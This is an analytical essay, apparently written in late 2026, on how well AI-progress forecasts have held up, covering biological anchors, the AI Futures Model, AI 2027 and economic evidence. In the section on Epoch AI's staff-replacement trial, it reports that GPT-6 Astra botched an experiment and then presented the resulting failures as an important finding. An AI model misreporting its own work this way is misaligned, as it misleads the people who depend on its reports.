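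Earlier swings in the forecasts are a reason not to give the latest swing too much weight. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the expected date for a fairly weak form of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason, and fell again in April 2022. Alexander reports that many users attributed the second fall to Google's PaLM model, which mostly confirmed what they already believed about larger models. The date barely moved after ChatGPT and GPT-4, which surprised most other people.

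### From one year to ten

Nearly all the graded tournament forecasts cover one or two years, while a forecast for 2036 covers ten. The short-range errors would matter a great deal over ten years if forecasters consistently underestimate the pace of AI progress. If they always assume half the true pace, for example, what they expect by 2036 will happen by about 2031. But if they only missed one change of trend, they can correct for it once, as Todd seems to have done, and their next errors could go either way.

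The tournament results don't show which it was. Dozens of forecasts about mathematics, programming and time horizons were too low in 2025 and 2026, but reasoning models improved all three at once. Someone who underestimated reasoning models would have missed on every question, so the misses are closer to one observation than to dozens.

AI Digest's survey is a more direct test of whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to longer ranges. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better on the 2025 questions, but the difference was within the range of chance. Lifland and Erdil, for example, could agree about next year's benchmark scores and still be decades apart on when AI will do most work, because they disagree about how much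 the scores mean outside the test. Another year of accurate score forecasts would do little to show which of them is right.

That leaves the 2016 survey as the best evidence about a full decade. In fields where a computer can check the answer, its respondents underestimated progress, as the tournament forecasters did, but by more. In robotics and some games, they overestimated it. Making every predicted date earlier would have improved their forecasts for mathematics but worsened those for laundry.

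## What structural models and scenarios predicted

Drawing a trend line requires measurements, and in 2016 nobody could have drawn one for essays written by AI. Scores just above zero aren't much more useful. If the best model scores 2 percent on a test and gains half a percentage point a year, a straight line reaches 100 percent in almost two centuries. Erdil thinks this is clearly the wrong way to forecast such abilities.

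Some forecasters therefore build *structural models*. They estimate what a machine would need for a task, such as computing power, data or research effort, and then work out when developers will have that much. These models can cover abilities that no AI has yet shown, but forecasters have to guess what those abilities require. *Scenarios* are dated stories of one possible future, and often take their dates from a structural model.

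### The brain as a yardstick

The human brain is proof that some machine can do everything people do, so it is the usual starting point for structural models. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 operations a second. He combined this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and predicted human-level AI in 2029.

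The method tolerates large errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the brain does ten times as much computing as Kurzweil thought, machines need 3.3 more doublings, which takes less than seven years. The method's weakness is that matching the brain's computing power isn't enough to match its abilities. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips match Kurzweil's figure, and companies owned far more than ten by 2023, but they didn't have a program that could use those chips as well as a brain uses its neurons.

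In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec, using much the same method as Kurzweil, predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040, 11 years later than the date Kurzweil gave that year, 2029. Kurzweil's prediction can't be judged yet, but it looks far more plausible in late 2026 than it did for most of the years since 1999. Many of his other predictions were inaccurate.

### Biological anchors

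In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a much more detailed version. Cotra asked when *transformative AI* would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Following the outline in *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's summary of the report, the method goes roughly like this:

1. Estimate how much computing the brain does.
2. Estimate how much computing it would take, with today's methods, to train a neural network that does as much.
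3. Reduce that amount each year as algorithms improve.
4. Project how much computing a developer could afford each year, from its price and from what companies are willing to spend.
5. Find the year in which the affordable amount exceeds the required amount.

The second step is the hardest, so Cotra used several estimates, the "anchors" of the title, and gave each a weight. One anchor is the computing a brain does while a person grows up. At 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 30 years, that comes to 10^24 operations, only about ten times what it took to train GPT-3. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated the computing done by every animal brain in the history of evolution. Nematode worms are so numerous that Cotra approximated the total from them alone. The anchors in between depended on whether an AI had to learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years.

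The median date was in the early 2050s. Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), finds that most of the strange-looking parts have held up well. The anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. Cotra also came close on how fast spending would grow and chips would get cheaper. But Cotra assumed algorithms would become 30 percent more efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI's later figure was 200 percent.

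Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended the model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Alexander says the model requires about a trillionfold increase in effective compute.

| Growth rates used | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Only computing power corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 |
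| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error. The table assumes constant growth from 2020, which gives a date of about 2042 for the first row and 2032 for the last. The full calculation gives similar dates. Davidson's version, which also lets AI speed up research, had a median of 2043. When John Crox ran it with Epoch AI's numbers in 2025, it gave 2030.

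Cotra based the 30 percent mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a famous 2012 system, had halved every 16 months, a gain of 68 percent a year. Cotra then lowered the rate because progress might be unusually fast on a narrow problem with a clear score. That was reasonable, but later research contradicted it, finding that algorithms improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already found most of the savings. Even without the reduction, the trillionfold increase would have taken about 18 years, so the choice of study contributed more to the error than the adjustment did.

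Cotra had warned readers that this part of the model had received the least work. The blogger Nostalgebraist noted the warning and complained that Cotra had spent time on the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that the model used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the price of computing. A range of values would have shown how much the forecast depended on them. With single values, the model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now consider likely.

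Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach. He expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, and argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would find better ones before then. Alexander thinks that no such paradigm has appeared, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates.

Alexander treats the corrected date of 2030 as a success because it matches what people in the field now believe, but those beliefs are also forecasts, so the match doesn't test the model. Only the model's growth rates have been properly tested so far, and one of them was badly wrong.

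### Searching for the brain's algorithm

In a 2025 calculation, Erdil lists four things that should together be enough for an AI to do any mental task a person can do: a computer that performs 10^15 operations a second, 10^24 operations of training, as much data as a person takes in over a lifetime, and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. For most tasks, developers already have the first three but still lack the algorithm. Erdil avoids predicting how fast algorithms will improve.

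Evolution found one. Physical limits on energy suggest that it did so with much less than 10^45 operations of useful computation, so a search of that size ought to succeed. AI developers have already used somewhere between 10^26 and 10^30 operations without success. Erdil doesn't know where in the remaining range the answer lies, so he gives each tenfold increase the same chance of reaching it. If developers have used 10^s operations so far and the total then grows by a factor of g,

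chance of success = log₁₀(g) / (45 − s).

Erdil expects the total to grow about a thousandfold by 2030. The chance of human-level AI by then is 3/19, or 16 percent, if s is 26, and 3/15, or 20 percent, if s is 30. He rounds this to 20 percent and halves it in case the model is wrong, which leaves 10 percent.

The next table starts from 10^28 operations, the middle of his range, and changes one assumption at a time.

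| Assumption | Chance by 2030, before halving |
|---|---|
| Erdil's upper limit of 10^45 and a thousandfold rise | 18% |
| Total computing rises only a hundredfold | 12% |
| Total computing rises ten-thousandfold | 24% |
| Upper limit of 10^39 | 27% |
| Upper limit of 10^51 | 13% |
| Half the probability lies in the next five tenfold steps | 30% |
| The first tenfold rise has already failed | 13% |

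The changes to the upper limit come from an argument about Cotra's evolution anchor. Repeating evolution on a computer would mean simulating the animals' surroundings as well as their brains, which could take far more computation than simulating the brains alone. However, a participant in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a forum discussion, thought that a clever simulation design might reduce the computation needed by a factor of a million.

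None of these changes affects the answer much, partly because the calculation leaves out most of what people argue about. It includes nothing about chatbots or agents, and would have given a similar answer before either existed. The answer depends most on the assumption that each tenfold step has an equal chance. If the chance were instead spread evenly over the number of operations itself, nearly all of it would lie close to 10^45, and the chance of success by 2030 would be about one in a hundred trillion.

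*Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* raises a more basic doubt about Cotra's report. Lin says nobody knows how to describe a set of possible designs that contains a good enough one and that a computer could search efficiently. If so, 10^45 operations might not be enough. Erdil thinks his 10 percent is too low because developers can use an algorithm worse than the brain's, make up for it with more training, and then run many copies of the result.

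The calculation also suggests how steady inputs could produce very unsteady results. If the total keeps growing at the same percentage rate until 2036, it will rise about a millionfold from its 2025 level, and the chance of human-level AI will rise to 35 percent. If growth slows to 1.5-fold a year after 2030, the chance will be 24 percent. In either case, human-level AI may or may not arrive within the decade, and the preceding years would look much the same whether or not it did.

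Erdil's approach gives a more testable prediction about the order in which AI will master tasks. Animals' ability to see and move evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while there has been almost no time for an ability to do algebra to evolve. People should therefore be hardest for AI to beat at physical skills, and easier to beat at scientific reasoning. By contrast, an influential 2023 study had treated a need for scientific skill as a sign that a job would be hard to automate. AI's record since then, strong in mathematics and weak at folding laundry, fits Erdil's order. However, he already knew about the first reasoning models, so the prediction was partly hindsight.

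### A model with a feedback loop

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, is mainly about what happens when AI does AI research. Its inputs include the leading company's computing power, the size of its research staff, and measurements of what AI can do. It runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain parameters.

In each simulation, people and AI write code together and use it to run experiments. The results make the software more efficient, which raises effective compute and so produces better AI. The better AI then writes more of the code and has better *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

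The two most important milestones are the *automated coder* and the *superhuman AI researcher*. An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Whether the loop runs away depends on how long each doubling of research speed takes compared with the one before. If the first takes a year and each later one takes r times as long as the last, n doublings take

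(1 − r^n) / (1 − r) years.

Suppose the first doubling takes one year and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. Ten doublings then take 26 years if r is 1.2 but only 3.2 years if r is 0.7, and at 0.7 even an unlimited number would take less than three and a half years. The model behind the *AI 2027* scenario used about 0.7. In the December 2025 version, the middle estimate was 1.2 when only research taste improved, and r was below 1 in 38 percent of simulations. More computing power and better coding would speed up progress further.

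With Eli Lifland's central estimates, the rewrite moved the forecast for a *superhuman coder*, a somewhat higher bar than an automated coder, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five added years came from giving early automation a smaller effect, since the old model had ignored the growing difficulty of research and also contained a bug. Slower growth in computing power and staff, counting the compute needed for experiments, and revised estimates of other numbers each added about a year. Only a little over half a year of the delay came from AI improving more slowly than expected.

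A single disputed assumption can matter as much. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the project, thinks each doubling of METR's time horizon should be easier than the last. If the horizon instead grew at a constant percentage rate, his date for an automated coder would move from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 using the faster doubling time since 2024.

The predicted dates then became earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. That summer, the group added two methods of estimating the date that don't rely on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the method the group prefers, which uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

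An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the group assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift from an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. Requiring an uplift of 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 adds almost a year, and a doubling time of three and a half months subtracts about six months.

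The two most important numbers are also hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported that their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo was struck that his time-horizon, revenue and uplift estimates all led to nearly the same date. These estimates are less independent than they look, because he chose the numbers for all three. The group admits that it may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed its existing views.

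### *AI 2027* against the calendar

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander, Lifland and two colleagues published *AI 2027*, which presents a forecast like this as a story. A fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The story includes many numbers so that people could check it against events as they happened.

The AI Futures Project graded its predictions by comparing the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. If a measure was predicted to rise by 10 points in a period and rose by 6, it moved at 60 percent of the predicted pace. In February 2026 the group put overall progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and in July a preliminary analysis raised this to about 75 percent. The group's summer update gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

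The predictions behind the average varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, compared with a prediction of $18 billion. The company's value reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

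The overall grade also depends on how one calculates it. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories raises the February figure from about 65 to 75 percent, and the median prediction was at 84 percent. Time horizons at 80 percent success were growing at 104 percent of the pace AI Futures Project had intended to predict, but at 66 percent of the pace in its published graph, because the graph contained a mistake. The group had also overestimated the starting point for how much AI speeds up software research, so AI could make real progress and still get a poor grade. In a reply to readers, the group argues that this may make the scenario look less accurate than it was.

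The scenario's final stage runs from January to December 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. This calculation assumes that events will follow the same path, only more slowly. The grades can't confirm this assumption, because nearly all of them concern steps that many other forecasters also expected, and the scenario's surprising claims are about 2027.

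The scenario's political predictions have already gone wrong. It predicted that by mid-2026 China would have merged its AI projects and given priority to acquiring computing power, but there is no sign that it has. The public also seems to pay less attention to AI than the scenario predicted, at least according to the survey the group had chosen to measure this. The scenario was more accurate about how far China trails in AI. It predicted a gap of about six months, and the group later estimated that Chinese models were about four months behind.

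### November 2026

Lifland and colleagues then concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That is about 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent.

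The group responded with several new estimates of when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
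| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The straight-line extrapolation of research taste assumes that AI research gets no faster than it is now, yet it still puts a superhuman researcher less than a year away. If that is right, even steady progress would bring large changes. But the forecast depends on the recent pace being real, and on a scale for research taste that nobody outside the group has tested much.

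The February date deserves the least trust. The model had given the event less than a 4 percent chance, so matching it meant discarding more than 96 percent of the simulations. In the ones that remained, several uncertain numbers had extreme values, and they came from a model that had just forecast badly. The date moves later if the simulations must also match the smaller speed-up estimated for May. The group says its search for what went wrong is still preliminary.

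*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes both the speed-up and what METR infers from it. Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings but later changed his mind. He points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause but did not do the same for experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. Under a model he borrows from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the trend growth in experiment compute would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 without any help from AI.

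Tadepalli also asks what the large speed-ups that staff report would mean in practice. In Greenblatt's model, making every researcher seven times as fast is worth about as much as having 49 times as many researchers. If AI gave Anthropic's researchers that speed-up, the company should prefer losing 98 percent of them to losing its best AI. Tadepalli doubts the researchers would accept that trade. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40 percent of their colleagues, which corresponds to a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

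The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic because OpenAI's researchers were choosing between the newest AI and GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful. Their answer therefore leaves out the help GPT-5.2 could give them. Even so, the gap between 1.3 and 7 is large.

Tadepalli's other main objection would stand even if METR's assessment were completely right. The assessment concerns AI research, where a computer can run experiments day and night. An AI that dominates experts in every field might need data from hospitals, factories and courts, which nobody can collect just by running more code. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

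Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position between them in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development.

### Stories that came due

Kokotajlo had written one earlier scenario, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He went year by year to 2026, describing what he thought would most plausibly follow from the year before. Collier (2026) goes through that scenario with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

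Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" predicted the technology well. He expected excitement about chatbots to build through 2023, with training runs costing more than $100 million. For 2025 he predicted that developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work longer before answering, in teams he called "bureaucracies". This is close to what reasoning models and agents do. He expected AI assistants to mature in 2026, with no effect on economic growth by then. He also predicted that the United States would limit chip sales to China in 2024, which it did in 2022.

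His biggest mistake was about how people would use AI. He expected so much automated propaganda that political groups would retreat to separate versions of the internet. He also thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024. And he expected developers to build agents by training language models on games such as *Diplomacy*, but they used mathematics, programming and web research instead.

The grades come from an interview with the forecaster, and many of the original predictions were too vague to score. Readers should also expect a scenario to contain mistakes. If it makes twenty independent claims, each with an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 1 percent. The fair test is whether the individual claims are more accurate than ordinary guesses made at the time, and few people in 2021 were predicting anything like this.

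In 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, described a typical large language model of 2030, which he called GPT2030, by measuring how fast each property was changing and extending the trend. He gave ranges for most of his forecasts, which makes them easier to grade than a narrative scenario.

Steinhardt's most distinctive forecasts were about how much work a 2030 model could do. The computing used to train GPT-3 was enough for it to produce about 9 × 10^11 tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. People think at about 380 words, or 505 tokens, a minute, so that output equals about 3,400 years of thinking at human speed. Steinhardt expected the figure for 2030 to be 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. If the model worked five times as fast as a person, 1.8 million copies running at once could do that much work in about ten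 weeks.

Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to prove well-posed theorems better than most professional mathematicians. AI's results in 2026 suggest this has happened about four years early. He also guessed, very roughly, that it could work for the equivalent of several human days before it needed a person to reset or guide it. METR's horizon of up to 27 hours is already more than three working days, though at a 50 percent success rate. He was less sure about physical work, giving a 40 percent chance that a general-purpose model could assemble a detailed model car by 2030.

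The AI Futures Project published its newest scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in 2026. It is hard to grade in the same way because it is closely tied to what its creators want to happen. Lifland and colleagues refer readers to it when they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments never make such an agreement, events through 2040 can't show whether the plan would have worked. Forecasters could still check some of its claims, such as how long AI companies would take to comply with a limit on computing power, if a government ever set one.

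### What nobody has checked

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by the American policy research organisation RAND, describes a field with few models and almost nobody checking them. The most influential AI forecasts usually come from one person or one small team, whereas weather forecasters and economists have competing groups that rebuild one another's models, look for errors in the code and try different assumptions. Crox's rerun of Davidson's model shows how useful outside work can be, since updating only the data moved the date by 13 years.

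RAND's researchers also note that nobody has a track record on the main question, since human-level AI would arrive only once and hasn't yet. An older analysis of 95 predictions found that the dates experts predicted looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

Some of the measurements used in the models also have weaknesses. OpenAI, for example, paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score.

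The review rates trends in computing power and investment as highly robust evidence and particular dates as weak evidence. It also rates the general shift towards earlier dates highly, because surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved in the same direction. That rating is probably too generous because, as the review says elsewhere, forecasters and AI companies share friends and incentives, so they can all make the same mistake. Cotra now works at METR, whose time horizons were used to set the dates in the AI Futures Model, and both Cotra and Kokotajlo gave comments on the review to RAND.

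## What AI has changed in work and the economy so far

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that about 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its release. Economists looking for AI's effect on economic output have mostly found spending on data centres, and only faint signs that people produce more because they use AI.

If AI changed work and output only a little over the last ten years, the impact version of the steady-progress claim requires only a little more change over the next ten, however much AI itself has improved.

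### Many users, light use

By the end of 2025, people were using AI for about 5.7 percent of work tasks, according to Todd's scorecard. If AI saved them a quarter of the time on each of those tasks, they would save about 1.4 percent of all working time. Output would rise by that much only if they spent the saved time on something equally useful.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, reviewed the American evidence for the Federal Reserve, mostly in June 2026. They found that consumers and firms were adopting AI rapidly, but that most firms used it lightly or not at all. American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but they think this more likely reflects causes that were already at work before generative AI spread. They judge AI's own effect on productivity growth to be small so far.

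Studies of AI's effect on jobs have had mixed results. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to other work. The same year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no measurable effect on pay or hours. Both findings could be right, because a firm can hire fewer beginners without changing the pay or hours of its existing workers, and beginners are a small part of the workforce.

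Output is also an incomplete measure of change. Someone who uses a free chatbot to make sense of a hospital letter gains something that GDP doesn't record. Daily life has probably changed more since 2016 than the economic statistics suggest, though nobody has a good measure of how much more.

### The part that comes from building

The clearest economic effect of AI comes from building data centres and filling them with chips. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated the size of this effect using the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy. He compared the actual economy with one in which data-centre spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend.

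By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above the old trend. Furman assumes that three quarters of the excess went on imports, mostly chips and other equipment. GDP counts only domestic production, so statisticians add an imported chip to investment and then subtract it as an import. The remaining quarter adds about 0.3 percent to GDP. The full model gives roughly the same figure after allowing for extra spending by people who build data centres and for higher interest rates.

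The boom in AI companies' share prices added about the same amount, because people spend more when their savings are worth more. Together, the two effects raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

These numbers seem to conflict with a figure that Furman made famous a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025. That figure included spending on imported equipment, and it didn't measure what growth would have been without the boom. Furman warned at the time that without it, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, so other industries would have grown more. The 2026 figures show signs of such crowding out. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from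 16.8 to 16.1 percent of GDP since 2023–24, although other causes may explain part of the fall.

A data centre adds to GDP while people are building it, even if its chips later sit idle, so none of this effect depends on whether AI is useful. Furman deliberately left out any gains from using AI. He believes these gains are beginning to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Data centre construction could grow much larger. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects about $10.3 trillion of American investment from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year. That would be a larger share of the economy than the country spent on canals, railways or electrification during their booms. Even so, Furman's model implies that if spending above trend keeps rising by half a percent of GDP every year, GDP will be only about 0.7 percent higher at the end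 of 2028 than it would otherwise be. A large effect on output would have to come from how people use the data centres.

### More code than software

Programming is the best place to look for the effects of AI use, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. Two studies from 2026 show how much the measured effect depends on what researchers count.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer submitted doubled, and the share later reversed didn't rise. According to an account by the MIT Sloan School of Management, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match.

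A simple calculation shows how most of the gain could disappear. Suppose writing code is 36 percent of the work of releasing a program, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing it, reviewing it and dealing with customers. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and leaves everything else alone, the whole job takes

0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 = 0.77

of the old time, so the same team can release about 30 percent more. Further improvement in coding alone would add little. Even if code cost no time at all, releases would rise by only 56 percent. The share of 36 percent is chosen to fit the result, so the sum doesn't prove that this is what happened. Developers may also be writing more code that nobody needed.

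The download figures are more discouraging than the release figures. If 30 percent more programs attract no more users, some of the additional programs are worth very little. Demand may catch up when people discover them, or the programs may not be very good.

### Do the tests overstate real work?

Programmers' output might also lag behind test scores because the scores are misleading. The most striking evidence for this comes from Naam, who found that benchmark-based horizons and the companies' own figures differed by factors of 33 and 41. He based the benchmark horizons on the Epoch Capabilities Index and took Google's figures from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the document released with the model. The ratios for the original *AI 2027* scenario are larger, at 111 and 114.

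Naam also projects a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success for the best models on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the companies' horizons must be about 12 and 9 minutes.

The 12-minute figure is hard to reconcile with what people at OpenAI say about agents. In September the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the intern works under human direction. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful jobs that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

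OpenAI's November figures, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), help to explain the 12 minutes. They show how often agents finished tasks without help, with the tasks grouped into bands by how long they would have taken a person. The last two rows of the table are a rough calculation that puts METR's S-shaped curve through the middle of each band.

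| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at 50% success | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Task length at 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The bottom row extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data, so it deserves little trust on its own, although it is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio. It may also explain why people disagree so sharply about these agents. The task length at which they succeed half the time more than doubled in seven months. That is a doubling time of about five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6. The task length at which they are reliable hardly changed. Naam looks at 80 percent success and finds OpenAI's horizon growing far more slowly than forecast, while someone looking at 50 percent would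 find the trend holding fairly well.

The kind of task affects agents' success at least as much as its length. Between August and October, agents succeeded unaided 79 percent of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, and 25 percent of the time when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. If they assign harder tasks as agents improve, the figures will understate the progress.

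One of three critics' objections that Naam lists is that the Epoch index may be a poor way to estimate a horizon. METR did not measure these horizons at 80 percent success, so some of the 33-fold gap could come from the conversion. But in November METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours at 50 percent success for public models, about 12 times the two and a quarter hours in the table. This comparison is loose because the tasks and models differ, but it suggests that a better index would shrink the gap without closing it.

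Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. If so, a forecast about the world's best model could still be right. But such a lead wouldn't explain the 33 and the 41, because in those comparisons the test estimate and the company's figure refer to the same models.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. METR checks that its tasks can be done, but a researcher at work may ask for something impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea is wrong. If 15 percent of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94 percent of the possible ones to succeed on 80 percent overall. With the slope from the earlier worked example of METR's curve, that makes the 80 percent horizon 3.6 times shorter. If 20 percent were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on all the rest. Impossible requests shorten the 50 percent horizon much less, which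 is one more reason to distrust the largest ratios.

METR and OpenAI also base their task times on different people. METR often times outsiders, who can be far slower than people who know the code, while OpenAI's estimates are for researchers doing their own work. A job that takes an insider 15 minutes might take a newcomer two hours, so the same agent could have a two-hour horizon by METR's measure and a 15-minute one by OpenAI's. This might explain a good part of the gap. For most employers, though, the shorter horizon is more relevant, because an agent would have to outperform people who already know the work.

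### When Epoch AI tried to replace its own staff

In a trial announced in October, Epoch AI graded the models' output rather than timing the work. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing a graphic, planning a research project and drafting a short article, and marked the results as it would mark an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

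That doesn't mean models could do 65 percent of the work. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every piece if a person had submitted it. The missing third also tended to be harder. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to write, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An editor who missed the mistake would have published something false, so somebody competent has to check everything.

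Because people have to check an agent's work, the time it saves can grow faster than its success rate. Suppose a job takes a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the attempt fails, the person starts from scratch. At March's success rate of 23 percent, the job takes an average of 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours, a saving of 6 percent. At October's 46 percent, it takes 2.1 hours, a saving of 29 percent. Doubling the success rate therefore increases the saving almost fivefold. This is one way ordinary progress could produce a sudden jump in impact after years of very little.

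Epoch AI's trial used to include making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable one on the first attempt, so Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work and has dropped it from the trial. That decision was sensible, but if Epoch AI keeps removing whatever models learn to do, the trial will show models failing at everything until there is almost nothing left to automate.

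Scores can also move quickly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard in November either. But Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, a month after its predecessor had scored 65. GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65 percent, although it scored almost the same as Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's benchmark index. That 17-point difference in office work is good evidence that benchmarks leave out a lot of what employers want.

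### Acemoglu's forecast

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would add to the American economy over ten years, and arrived at about 0.7 percent. People often quote the figure as the sceptic's forecast. Erdil sets out how Acemoglu got there:

1. Language models could help with or take over about 20 percent of tasks, measured by the wages people earn for them.
2. Automation would be worth the cost for about 23 percent of those tasks, which is 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent of all tasks.
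3. On those tasks, AI would cut labour costs by about 30 percent.
4. Labour makes up about half of what the tasks cost, so the total saving on them is about 15 percent.

If the economy can do 4.6 percent of its work for 15 percent less, it saves 0.046 × 0.15, or 0.7 percent overall. Erdil gets 0.8 percent because a firm that spends 15 percent less on each unit can make 17.6 percent more for the same money. The saving is a gain in productivity, and output would rise slightly more if firms invested more as a result.

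The calculation multiplies its numbers together, so changing all of them slightly can change the answer a lot, even if changing only one would have little effect.

| Assumption | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's numbers | 0.7% |
| AI can help with 60% of tasks instead of 20% | 2.1% |
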